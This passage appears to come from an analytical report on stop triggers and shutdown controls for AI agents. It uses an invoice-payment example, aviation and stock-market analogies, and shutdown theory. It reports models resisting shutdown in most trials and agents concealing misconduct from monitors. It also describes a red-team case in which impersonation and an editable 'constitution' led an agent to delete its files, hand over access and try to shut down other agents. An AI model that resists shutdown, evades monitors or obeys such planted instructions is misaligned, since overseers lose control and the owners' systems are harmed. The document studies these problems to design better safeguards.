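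A better model can also make a trigger less useful. In the earlier example, ten of the invoice agent's 100,000 actions were harmful, and about one alarm in 106 was right, which was enough to justify a stop. If a new model reduces the harmful actions to one, the same detector will be right about once in 1,050 alarms, or 0.095%. This is below the 0.25% threshold, so the firm would lose money by stopping the agent at every alarm.

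New tools can change what a signal counts. If the firm gives the agent a tool that pays fifty invoices at once, a trigger that counts payment requests will record one request instead of fifty.

Limits often creep up when an agent takes on new work. Suppose the firm starts paying $180,000 in wages through the agent once a month, and raises the daily limit from $50,000 to $250,000 to avoid a pause on payday. The higher limit applies all month, so on an ordinary day the agent can now send about five times as much to fraudsters before it pauses. Nobody chose to accept that risk, and a separate limit for payday would have avoided it.

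### Tired and trusting overseers

Many triggers respond by asking a person what to do, so they can drift if that person gets worse at overseeing the agent. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on earlier research about automation to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe approval fatigue, a form of alarm fatigue in which people stop paying close attention to repeated requests, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Overseers can also lose the skills they need to recognise errors, because the agent now does the work that kept those skills in practice.

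Reviewer fatigue can make a trigger ineffective even when its detector is good. Suppose the invoice firm's detector catches 95% of harmful payments and refers each one to the finance manager. If she rejected them as rarely as Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands, the trigger as a whole would stop about 16% of harmful payments early in a session and fewer than 5% after fifty requests.

Reducing the number of alarms helps only up to a point because, as Perez notes, people also become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely requires action. A manager who receives one alarm a year may be no better prepared for it than one who receives fifty a day.

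The content of requests seems to matter as well as their number. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users therefore do not approve everything by reflex, though plans may contain more to disagree with. Permission requests often give users little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports it analysed, 31 involved uninformative requests like this and 80 involved automatic approval.

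Over a longer period, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest. The rise was smaller between the early and late halves of each reviewer's history, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths, and reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most.

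This pattern fits fatigue, but it would also appear if the agents' code had improved, since better code would deserve more approvals and need fewer comments. Yu and colleagues found that approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. That doesn't separate the two explanations, because either one would affect only the agents' code. They also linked the rise in approvals of the agents' code more to each reviewer's experience than to the date, which is some evidence against the better-code explanation. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, and they had no direct measure of the code's quality.

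A rising approval rate is therefore weak evidence of drift by itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, since they may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. To tell these explanations apart, a firm would need to know how many of the approved actions were harmful.

### The go-around rule in aviation

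Even highly trained people with a precise rule can become used to tolerating warnings. Airlines treat a landing approach as unstable if, below a set height, the aircraft exceeds limits on factors such as speed, rate of descent or flight path. The crew must then usually abandon the landing and climb away, which is called a go-around. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, put compliance at about 3%. Roughly 4% of approaches are unstable, so in every 1,000 approaches the rule calls for about 40 go-arounds and crews carry out about one.

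A survey of 2,340 pilots for the project helps explain why. Those who had continued an unstable approach generally reported a normal landing, considered their company's criteria unrealistic, and mostly did not expect a reprimand. Blajev and Curtis call this the "normalization of deviance", in which breaking a rule becomes ordinary practice. Yet looking back, the pilots tended to agree that they should have decided differently.

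The trigger is also part of the problem. Crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, and Blajev and Curtis accept that the existing criteria may require go-arounds when the risk of landing is very low. The criteria also miss many dangerous landings. Over a 16-year period, just over half of the landings in which an aircraft left the runway followed a fully stable approach.

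Compliance has been low for many years, so the 3% figure is evidence of a settled habit but not of how it began. The habit isn't inevitable, since a couple of airlines reported close to 100% compliance.

An overseer of an AI agent could easily learn the same tolerance. If one alarm in 106 is right and the invoice firm's manager dismisses fifty in a row, there is a 62% chance that none of those payments was fraudulent. The alarms would then seem worthless to her, even though obeying them would have saved the firm money on average.

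### Whether recalibration can correct drift

The firm can correct some drift by regularly comparing its trigger's readings with what happened afterwards and resetting the threshold. This can work when the signal still carries information about the danger, as it does after the noise grows or a new model makes fewer mistakes. But once scanning software has erased the misspellings that used to reveal forgeries, the firm needs a different signal, because resetting the threshold cannot help.

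To reset a threshold, the firm needs recent cases with the agent's current model, tools and work, each with its reading and a reliable judgement of whether the action was harmful. It needs cases on both sides of the threshold, including enough harmful ones to estimate how many the trigger misses.

A firm rarely learns of a missed stop, because nobody has a reason to look when the trigger doesn't fire. If the trigger wrongly stops a payment, the unpaid supplier soon phones. But if the agent pays a forged invoice, the firm may find out only when the real supplier asks for its money weeks later. If the invoice was for something nobody had ordered, the firm may never find out. A firm that recalibrates from the cases it notices will see many false stops and few missed ones, so it will tend to raise the threshold again.

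Random checks are a poor way to detect drift when harm is rare. Suppose the detector has drifted and now misses five of the ten harmful actions in 100,000. If the firm checks 1,000 of the roughly 99,000 actions the detector did not flag, it has only a 5% chance of finding any of the five. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to check about 45% of the unflagged actions.

The same difficulty explains why Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test its classifier on. Claude had to attempt each one in a real session, and someone had to notice and label it.

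The labels can drift too. If the manager approves 400 payments without reading them, the firm's records will show 400 harmless payments, and a threshold based on those records will reflect her inattention. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar loop in training, where developers treat a tired overseer's approval as a sign of success and so reward outputs that are easy to approve. A shortage of recorded incidents isn't reassuring either, because, as Perez points out, the risk may have become harder to see.

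A firm can create some of the missing data by planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known mistakes into an agent's output to test whether the overseer catches them. The invoice firm could send itself forged invoices and count how many get through. Anthropic similarly had the safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic also strengthened the classifier. In a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

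Planted errors test a trigger only on the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic cautions against treating 7% as the rate in real use. The invoice firm would likewise learn little from its test forgeries about a new kind of fraud.

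## How people game a trigger

A trigger can drift by accident, but some people gain from interfering with one. Gaming a trigger means changing whether it fires without changing what its designers wanted it to detect. A clerk might game the invoice agent's trigger to keep payments moving, an outsider might do it to stop them, and the company that sells the agent might do it to look safe to a customer or regulator.

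Openly loosening a trigger is different from gaming it. Claude Code users who let certain commands run without approval change the rule itself, and anyone who reads their settings can see the change. Gaming leaves the rule in place, so the firm may keep relying on it.

### Keeping the agent running

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Some customers break a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid the report. This practice, called structuring, is a crime even if the customer earned the money honestly, because it hides the transaction from investigators.

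Suppose the invoice firm has a similar limit, and its agent pauses before any payment above $5,000 so that the finance manager can decide. A genuine $9,000 invoice is due today, but the manager is in meetings all afternoon. If a clerk has the supplier reissue it as two $4,500 invoices, the agent pays both without pausing. Nobody has stolen anything, but the manager didn't get to make a decision that the firm wanted to reserve for her.

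The clerk's incentives differ from the firm's. A false stop takes up the clerk's time and may lose them a bonus, while the firm bears nearly all the loss from a fraud. In the threshold formula, C/(C + L), the clerk's own loss, L, is close to zero, so the threshold is close to 1 and almost no pause seems worthwhile to the clerk.

Let g be what the clerk gains by avoiding a pause, k the effort of splitting the invoice, q the chance of getting caught and F the penalty. Splitting pays when

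**g > k + qF.**

With a $20 bonus for paying on time, $2 of effort and a 2% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $900 to deter the clerk. If the chance is 20%, a penalty of just over $90 is enough. The firm could also stop paying the bonus, which would remove most of the motive.

Splitting also distorts the firm's records, which would show fewer payments above $5,000 and a cluster just below it. An auditor might notice the cluster, but suppliers also have honest reasons to bill in instalments, so it wouldn't prove that any particular invoice was split to avoid the trigger.

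### Stopping someone else's agent

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers tried to break agents with email accounts, chat access and control of their own computers. One tester asked an agent called Ash for private information. Ash refused and referred the tester to its owner, Chris. The tester then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the account's permanent ID did not match Chris's and refused again.

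In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name as proof of identity. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory and settings, handed over administrative access, and began preparing to shut down. The case summary reports that it complied with the shutdown order, but the caption to the exchange describes only the preparation.

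Another tester disrupted Ash without impersonating anyone. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them called each remedy it offered inadequate. Ash eventually agreed to leave the server and refused to deal with other users. It said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but still replied whenever someone new addressed it. This lasted over an hour, until its owner told it to stay.

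An outsider can also use one agent against others. A third tester persuaded Ash to follow a shared "constitution" that the tester could edit, then added instructions that led Ash to try to shut down other agents. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, and their agents resisted some of the other attacks, so these cases show what can happen but not how often.

Letting anyone stop an agent is a weakness partly because an attacker can choose when to do it. Halting the invoice agent might cost $50 on an ordinary day but $2,000 on payday. Malicious stops are a familiar problem on railways. Perez cites a British train operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of about 19 minutes each.

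False stops can also make a later fraud easier. In the earlier example, obeying the firm's detector was worthwhile as long as more than 0.25% of its alarms were right. An outsider could bring the share of correct alarms down to that threshold by adding 2,800 false alarms to the usual 1,000 or so. If the outsider added more, the firm would save money by ignoring its detector, unless it could tell the planted alarms from the others.

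### Looking safe to a regulator or customer

Regulators approve a car for sale only if its exhaust stays within set limits in a laboratory test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect the test and run their full emissions controls only during it. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, and Perez cites a consumer settlement of about $10 billion.

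The laboratory measured the exhaust from Volkswagen's cars correctly, but the cars ran differently outside it. A company selling invoice agents could do the same by setting a strict fraud threshold during a customer's trial and a looser one afterwards, when false stops would bring complaints. The customer would get accurate trial results but learn little from them about ordinary use. An AI agent may also change its own behaviour under test, without people devising the scheme as they did at Volkswagen.

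A company that decides for itself whether its trigger has fired has less need to deceive anyone, because it can choose lenient tests or give itself the benefit of the doubt when the results are unclear. An organisation that avoids finding out about a risk may also avoid the EU's duty to suspend a high-risk system, and a provider that never looks for violations may never face California's 96-hour deadline for revoking a licence.

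The leading AI companies' safety policies depend on this kind of judgement. OpenAI's policy commits the company to halting development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, the company reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

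OpenAI itself disclosed the problem, and it may have judged the case correctly. But it also ran the tests, interpreted the results and decided how much work to pause, so outsiders had little basis for checking its decision.

Self-judged triggers sometimes lead to real stops. Perez reports that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had delayed its development twice that year. One delay followed the discovery that a model in training was earning reward in unintended ways. Anthropic announced neither delay at the time, so outsiders could not have known that its safeguards had led it to stop.

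### Circuit breakers in stock markets

People can change a trigger's behaviour without trying to cheat it, by acting before it fires. Market-wide circuit breakers on stock exchanges have been a large-scale test of this. They halt trading when a share index falls by a set amount from the previous day's close. US exchanges introduced them in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, to give investors time to gather information instead of selling in a panic.

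China introduced its own stock market circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its markets. It tracked the CSI 300, an index of 300 major companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. According to BOFIT (2016), a Bank of Finland research institute, a rise or fall of more than 5% halted trading for 15 minutes, and one of more than 7% ended it for the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell through both limits, reaching the second only seven minutes after the first halt. It fell through both again on Thursday. HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) gives 9:58 as the time Shanghai's main market closed for the day, 28 minutes after it opened. The first halt took up 15 of those minutes.

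The Chinese regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. In a statement quoted in Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, it said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had a "magnet effect", leading investors to sell as the index approached a limit.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of how this could happen. The market opens at a price S₀ and closes for the rest of the day if the price falls to (1 − α)S₀, where α is the largest fall allowed. Two groups of investors disagree about what the shares are worth, and the more optimistic group borrows money to buy more of them. The magnet effect then arises in four steps:

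1. A closed market traps investors, who cannot sell if the news gets worse. Anyone who has borrowed to buy shares may be unable to repay.
2. The optimists therefore cannot hold shares with borrowed money when the market closes, so the closing price has to fall to what the pessimists will pay.
3. The optimists anticipate this and start selling before the limit.
4. Their selling lowers the price and makes it more volatile, which makes a halt more likely.

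Suppose the optimists value a share at $100 and hold 80% of the wealth, while the pessimists value it at $90. With no breaker, the price is roughly the wealth-weighted average of the two values, or $98. At a halt it drops to $90, a fall of about $8. If the pessimists held half the wealth, the price with no breaker would be about $95, and the fall would be about $5. This is why, in the model, a breaker amplifies volatility most when the pessimists have little of the wealth.

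The effect is negligible far from the limit and generally grows as the price approaches it. The effect disappears very close to the limit, because the price would almost certainly reach the limit anyway.

Nobody in the model wants to set off the breaker, so this is not gaming in the strict sense. A similar rush could affect the invoice agent. Suppose it usually pays $40,000 a day and is set to pause at $50,000. Once the day's total reaches $35,000, departments that fear a pause may submit $12,000 of tomorrow's invoices early. With the $5,000 of ordinary payments still to come that day, the total reaches $52,000 and causes the pause they were trying to avoid.

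Chen and colleagues warn that data from before a breaker existed can severely understate how often it will fire. The invoice firm would make this mistake if it based its limit on daily totals from a time when nobody had a reason to rush.

### Evidence for and against the magnet effect

In the published version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compared the model with trades from 2013 to 2020 in a heavily traded contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, volatility rose at an increasing rate as the market neared the level that triggers the breaker, trading increased and sharp falls became more likely.

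This pattern fits the model, but a market near its circuit breaker has already fallen several per cent, and falling markets tend to be volatile anyway. The pattern alone doesn't show whether traders fear a halt or the bad news that caused the fall.

The main evidence on the other side comes from March 2020, when the early spread of COVID-19 set off the US breaker four times. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, reports in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. A group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm.

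Exchanges run the breakers, so both groups were judging their own work. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the market's opening, one after a single second, which left little time for a magnet effect to develop during the trading day. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports a more mixed result. Volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but the halts encouraged people to buy the worst-hit shares and helped stabilise the market overall.

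The distance between limits may explain some of the difference between the two countries. China's second limit was two percentage points beyond its first, so investors returning from a halt had good reason to sell quickly. The US breaker had a similarly small gap in October 1997, when it halted trading after a fall of about 4.5% and closed the market at about 7%. The market reached the second limit 24 minutes after trading resumed. By 2020, the US limits were 7% and 13%, and the market did not reach the second limit after any of the four halts. Seven halts in two very different markets cannot prove that the gap was responsible, but a firm using graded limits would be wise to leave a wide gap between them.

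A circuit breaker may be worth having even if the magnet effect is real. Chen and colleagues found that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally.

Changing the signal might also help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a model in which a halt based on volatility causes fewer side effects than one based on price. Hui Chen, the finance professor who led the research, told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct evidence that a market has stopped working properly. The invoice firm could similarly pause payments to unconfirmed bank accounts, which would give honest departments no reason to rush.

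### Authentication

Ash accepted the impostor because it relied on a display name. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent user ID to the agent's instructions, so that it can recognise the owner in any channel. This works only on a platform that has such IDs, so an agent that also takes orders by email needs another form of proof. Perez recommends having a system independent of the agent verify who is giving an order and whether that person may give it.

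The drawback is that a person who sees the danger may not be able to prove their authority in time. Perez gives the example of an agent that lets a connected oven overheat when the only person at home is a child without an account. Washington's transit authority once made a similar trade-off by not publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would use them. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

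A firm can reduce this problem by requiring stronger proof for more damaging orders. Any employee might be able to pause the invoice agent for fifteen minutes, while deleting its files or changing its owner would require the manager's verified approval. Someone could still abuse the short pauses, and a penalty would deter them only if the firm could identify them. Authentication also wouldn't stop the clerk who splits invoices, because the clerk has permission to use the agent.

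### Totals instead of single-item limits

The firm can catch the split $9,000 invoice by adding up everything it pays a supplier over thirty days and pausing the agent when the total passes $5,000. US banks similarly must add up cash transactions that they know one person made on the same day.

Totals cause more false stops. A supplier that sends a genuine $1,500 invoice every week would exceed the limit within a month, though none of its invoices needs the manager's approval. If the firm had forty such suppliers and each stop cost $50, it would spend about $2,000 a month on needless stops. It could set a separate limit for each supplier based on past invoices, but would then have to keep those limits up to date. The firm also has to know which payments to add together, which is difficult if one business bills under several names.

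When many people share one total, each payment uses up part of everyone's allowance, which creates the rush described earlier. Keeping a separate total for each supplier largely avoids this.

### Undisclosed thresholds

People cannot deliberately stay just below a limit they do not know. Secrecy might also weaken a magnet effect, since traders could not tell how close a halt was. But traders who knew a halt was possible might start selling after smaller falls. Chen and colleagues' model assumes investors know the limit, so it cannot show which effect would be stronger.

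Much of the harm from keeping the limit secret falls on honest people. A supplier that does not know the limit cannot plan around a possible pause or ask for approval in advance. If its payment stops, it cannot tell whether the firm applied the rule correctly, which makes the decision hard to challenge. The firm could also change the limit without telling anyone, or apply it more strictly to some suppliers than to others.

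Keeping the limit secret may not stop the people most likely to game the trigger. Clerks who use the agent every day will gradually learn which payments go through, but a new supplier will not, so a secret limit can favour insiders.

US banking law sets a public reporting threshold of $10,000, but banks must also report transactions that appear designed to avoid it, and they may not tell the customer. This makes the threshold harder to evade, but customers cannot correct a mistaken report they do not know about.

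Random checks keep much of the benefit of secrecy while leaving the rule public. The firm could announce that it reviews a random 5% of payments below the limit, and that reviewers also look at the supplier's other recent invoices. Splitting an invoice in two would then raise the chance of a review from 5% to 1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%, and splitting it into ten would raise it to about 40%. If every review exposed the split, the penalty needed to deter the clerk would fall from $900 to about $185. A firm that makes 2,000 such payments a month would spend about 17 hours a month on the checks, at ten minutes each.

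### Outside audit

Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road, where the company did not control the conditions. An auditor of invoice agents could similarly send test forgeries without warning during ordinary work, then compare the results with those from the vendor's trial. A scheduled audit would be easier to game because the vendor could make the trigger more sensitive that day.

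Companies have reasons to refuse the access that unannounced tests require. The auditor would see confidential payments, and thieves could target its credentials. Auditors of advanced AI models may also need access to the models, which would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Perez argues that outside evaluators should still have enforceable rights to inspect models and testing methods, challenge a company's findings and get answers from the supervising authority.

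Current arrangements give auditors less power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but only voluntarily. Connecticut will run a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which approved organisations can check whether AI models meet safety standards but cannot compel a company to take part.

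The order in which people learn of a problem also matters. Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that identifies a serious incident while using a high-risk system must inform the provider before the authorities. This gives the provider, which has the most to lose, time to shape the account before the authorities hear it. Perez recommends reporting such incidents to both at the same time. That would leave the provider less time to do this, but the authorities would have to sort through more unchecked reports.

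## When the agent itself gains by influencing its trigger

A clerk splits an invoice when a pause would cost the clerk more than the splitting does. An agent that earns reward for finished work can be in the same position. Suppose finishing a task is worth V to the agent and a stop is worth S. "Worth" and "prefer" describe a consistent pattern in the agent's choices here, and imply nothing about feelings. If the trigger stops the agent with probability q, the expected value of the run is (1 − q)V + qS. If the agent can lower that probability to q′ at a cost of k, it gains by doing so when

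**(q − q′)(V − S) > k.**

If finishing is worth 10 to the agent and being stopped is worth 0, cutting the chance of a stop from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the agent's expected value by 0.2 × 10 = 2. The agent gains overall if the downsides of doing so total less than 2.

The incentive reverses when a stop is worth more to the agent than finishing. Suppose finishing earns 10 points, and a designer tries to make stops acceptable by giving the agent 12 points for each one. Raising the chance of a stop from 0.3 to 0.8 then earns the agent an average of 0.5 × 2 = 1 extra point, so it gains by setting off its own trigger. The incentives to cause and to avoid a stop both disappear only if the two outcomes are worth exactly the same, and a small error in either direction brings one of them back.

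False stops give an agent more incentive to avoid being stopped. The most an agent can gain by influencing its trigger is q(V − S), which is 3 in the first example. If the monitor has a 1% error rate per step and so halts 87% of harmless long runs, as in the earlier example, an agent doing honest work could gain up to 8.7.

### The dilemma of responsive triggers

An agent can influence any trigger that responds to its behaviour. Making the trigger independent of that behaviour, for example by halting the agent at a random time each month, prevents this but also means the trigger gives the agent no reason to behave well.

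Suppose the invoice agent has to confirm new bank details before each payment. If it does, finishing is worth 10. If it skips the check it saves time, and finishing is worth 12. Under a purely random halt the chance of a stop is the same either way, so skipping always pays. With a trigger that looks for skipped checks, the agent has three options:

- **Do the check.** The trigger wrongly stops 5% of these runs, so the expected value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.
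- **Skip it openly.** The trigger stops 60% of these runs, leaving 0.4 × 12 = 4.8.
- **Skip it and hide the fact.** The trigger stops only 10% of these runs, leaving 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, minus the cost of hiding.

The trigger deters open misconduct, but doing the check is the agent's best option only if hiding itself takes more than 1.3 off its reward. A designer should therefore aim to make good behaviour the only easy way to keep the trigger from firing. One way is to catch more than about 21% of hidden cases, which makes doing the check better than hiding even if hiding itself takes nothing off the reward. Another is to stop rewarding the time saved, so that finishing is worth 10 with or without the check and hiding yields at most 9.

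The dilemma remains even if a person holds the stop button. The finance manager decides when to press it based on what she sees, and the agent wrote much of what she sees.

### Causal diagrams of the two routes

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to work out which incentives a design can create. A diagram shows the agent's decision, the utility it pursues and other relevant variables, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. An arrow from a variable into the decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

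The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if influencing that variable is a means of gaining utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. The invoice agent has two such paths through the trigger's signal:

- conduct → harm → signal → stop → reward
- conduct → signal → stop → reward

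On the upper path, the agent keeps the signal low by avoiding harm, which is what the firm wants. On the lower path, the agent's conduct changes the signal directly, without changing the harm. The firm can try to remove the arrow from conduct to signal, for example by reading payments from the bank's records instead of the agent's own summary. The agent could then change the signal only by changing how much harm it does.

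Everitt and colleagues make a similar change to a system that recommends posts. A system rewarded for users' clicks has an incentive to alter their opinions so that they click more predictably. The change removes that incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts users would make with their original opinions.

A diagram shows which routes exist but not which is easier for the agent. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives, so a designer still needs estimates like those for the skipped check. The method also depends on a complete diagram. A firm that doesn't know its agent can write to a log will leave out that arrow and wrongly conclude that the signal is safe.

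Obeying a stop requires a different incentive. A *response incentive* exists when every optimal policy changes the agent's decision in response to a variable, such as a stop button. An agent should respond to the button without trying to control it, but these happen at different times. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore split the agent's choice in two:

early decision → human → later decision → shutdown → human utility

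The agent's early decision can influence whether the human asks it to stop, and its later decision is whether to obey. An agent that obeys every request could still fail by preventing the human from making a justified one. Carey and Everitt also separate the decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which counts as complete only when any other agents the system has created have also stopped.

Their standard for a good agent, summarised in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024), covers both decisions. The agent must always shut down on request, shutting down must never be harmful, and the agent must ensure that the human asks for a shutdown whenever carrying on would do more harm than good on average. An agent that keeps its overseer uninformed fails the last condition even if it never disobeys.

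### Thornley's three theorems

The incentive formula assumes that the agent maximises expected value. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reaches similar conclusions from weaker assumptions. The agent in the First Theorem has a shutdown button and three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes the probability of a press and nothing else. Thornley assumes that:

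- the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer;
- it thinks at least one step ahead and judges each action by what it expects to follow;
- it does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to influence the button;
- it does not care how probability is divided among prospects it is indifferent between;
- its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
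- it prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers the button pressed. In the first case, the core of the proof is that trying to prevent a press shifts probability from the outcome the agent likes less to the one it likes more, and by assumption the attempt itself does not matter to the agent.

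This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows that many useful agents will rarely lack such a preference. The theorem keeps the assumptions of transitivity and independence from other options, and adds *completeness*. A complete agent with no preference between two prospects must be exactly indifferent between them. Under the theorem's assumptions, anything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other, and anything it likes less than one it also likes less than the other. Any improvement to one prospect therefore makes the agent prefer that prospect.

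Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. It can discover zero to five facts in either a short run or a long run, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can lack a preference between the two runs in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short run or the long one, so it has a reason to influence when the button is pressed.

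The First Theorem leaves out what the agent loses by influencing the button, such as time for its task. The Third Theorem accounts for this loss. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of other available options, and that a number can represent how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. The agent must be indifferent between two runs with the same numbers and the same time of shutdown. It must also be patient enough to accept some loss now for a larger gain later. Under these assumptions, whenever the agent would make such a trade, it would also accept a loss at an earlier step either to prevent or to cause a later shutdown.

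For example, suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and does not care whether it shuts down immediately or after an idle step. It would then give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid a shutdown at the second. A more patient agent would accept a larger sacrifice (k in the incentive formula). Patience is also much of what makes an agent useful for long tasks.

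Thornley uses the theorems to search for solutions, since an agent that will never interfere with the button must violate at least one of their conditions. One option is to give up completeness, which leads to proposals for agents that are neutral about when they stop.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts Thornley's proof but disputes what it shows about catastrophic risk. Thorstad argues that people who worry about such risks need to show that it is hard to build a capable agent that will stop when asked if its actions would lead to catastrophe, whereas the First Theorem concerns a case where nobody has asked the agent to do anything.

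According to Thorstad, a request changes the situation in two ways. It is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, so an agent that wants to avoid disaster may now prefer to stop. It also expresses a human wish, and an agent that cares about human wishes would not be indifferent between respecting and defying it, which violates Thornley's third assumption. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to.

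Thornley argues that it is hard to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of that standard and still care enough about people to heed an urgent warning. Anyone who disagrees would need a separate argument that agents will badly misunderstand what people want, or be almost indifferent to it.

This is a good reply to the claim that the theorems alone establish a risk of catastrophe. It helps less with automatic triggers, because the agent can influence the signal before anyone has made a request. A stop is also only as informative as the trigger that caused it. If one alarm in 106 is right, an agent that treats the alarm as evidence will still conclude that its payment is probably genuine. It will agree to stop only if it weighs a missed fraud against a false stop the way the firm does.

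### Rewarding a silent trigger

If a developer tries to remove this problem by training the agent not to set off its trigger, the training can reinforce hiding harm as well as avoiding it. The reward is based on the trigger's signal rather than on the harm itself, so an agent that hides the harm it does can earn the same reward as one that does none.

Suppose the agent earns a bonus b whenever the trigger stays silent, and hidden misconduct earns it an extra m. Let h be the chance that the trigger fires on honest work, and c the chance that it fires on hidden misconduct. Honest work earns more only if

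**b(c − h) > m.**

If the trigger fires on 15% of hidden misconduct and 5% of honest work, and m is 1, any bonus above 10 makes honesty the better choice. But if it fires on only 4% of hidden misconduct, honest work sets it off more often than misconduct does, and a larger bonus makes concealment more attractive. This could easily happen with a trigger that counts an agent's expressions of doubt. An honest agent that admits when it is unsure would earn less than an agent that makes the same mistakes but writes confidently.

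In an experiment OpenAI published in 2025, a model trained under strong pressure to satisfy a monitor still misbehaved but gave the monitor fewer signs of it.

If a stop cuts off further reward, an agent gains by keeping its trigger from firing, even without an explicit bonus for doing so. A company that tests several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the fewest stops applies similar but weaker pressure.

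A developer could instead penalise attempts to influence the trigger, but Thornley doubts that this can provide much assurance. The agent may learn to avoid only the methods it met in training, because "influencing the button" has no simple definition. Even a general aversion might be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain, and nobody can yet reliably measure how strong the aversion is.

Thorstad is more optimistic about how far such lessons carry over. A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumes that training places no limits on what an agent values in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad replies that current models do generalise. A model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another. So it is plausible that an agent trained to honour stop requests will usually honour new ones. This is weaker evidence that an agent won't try to influence a signal,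 because in training the developer can penalise only the attempts it notices.

### How often agents obey a request to stop

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report the best-known high rates of shutdown resistance in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. In more than 100,000 trials, thirteen models had to solve a series of simple problems and learned partway through that a shutdown was coming. As Thorstad reports, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials without an instruction to allow the shutdown. Adding that instruction cut the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Giving shutdown priority over any other instruction cut Grok 4's rate to 2%.

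The instruction's wording and placement strongly affected whether models obeyed it. Models were less likely to obey when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. In some conditions, resistance reached 97% despite an explicit instruction.

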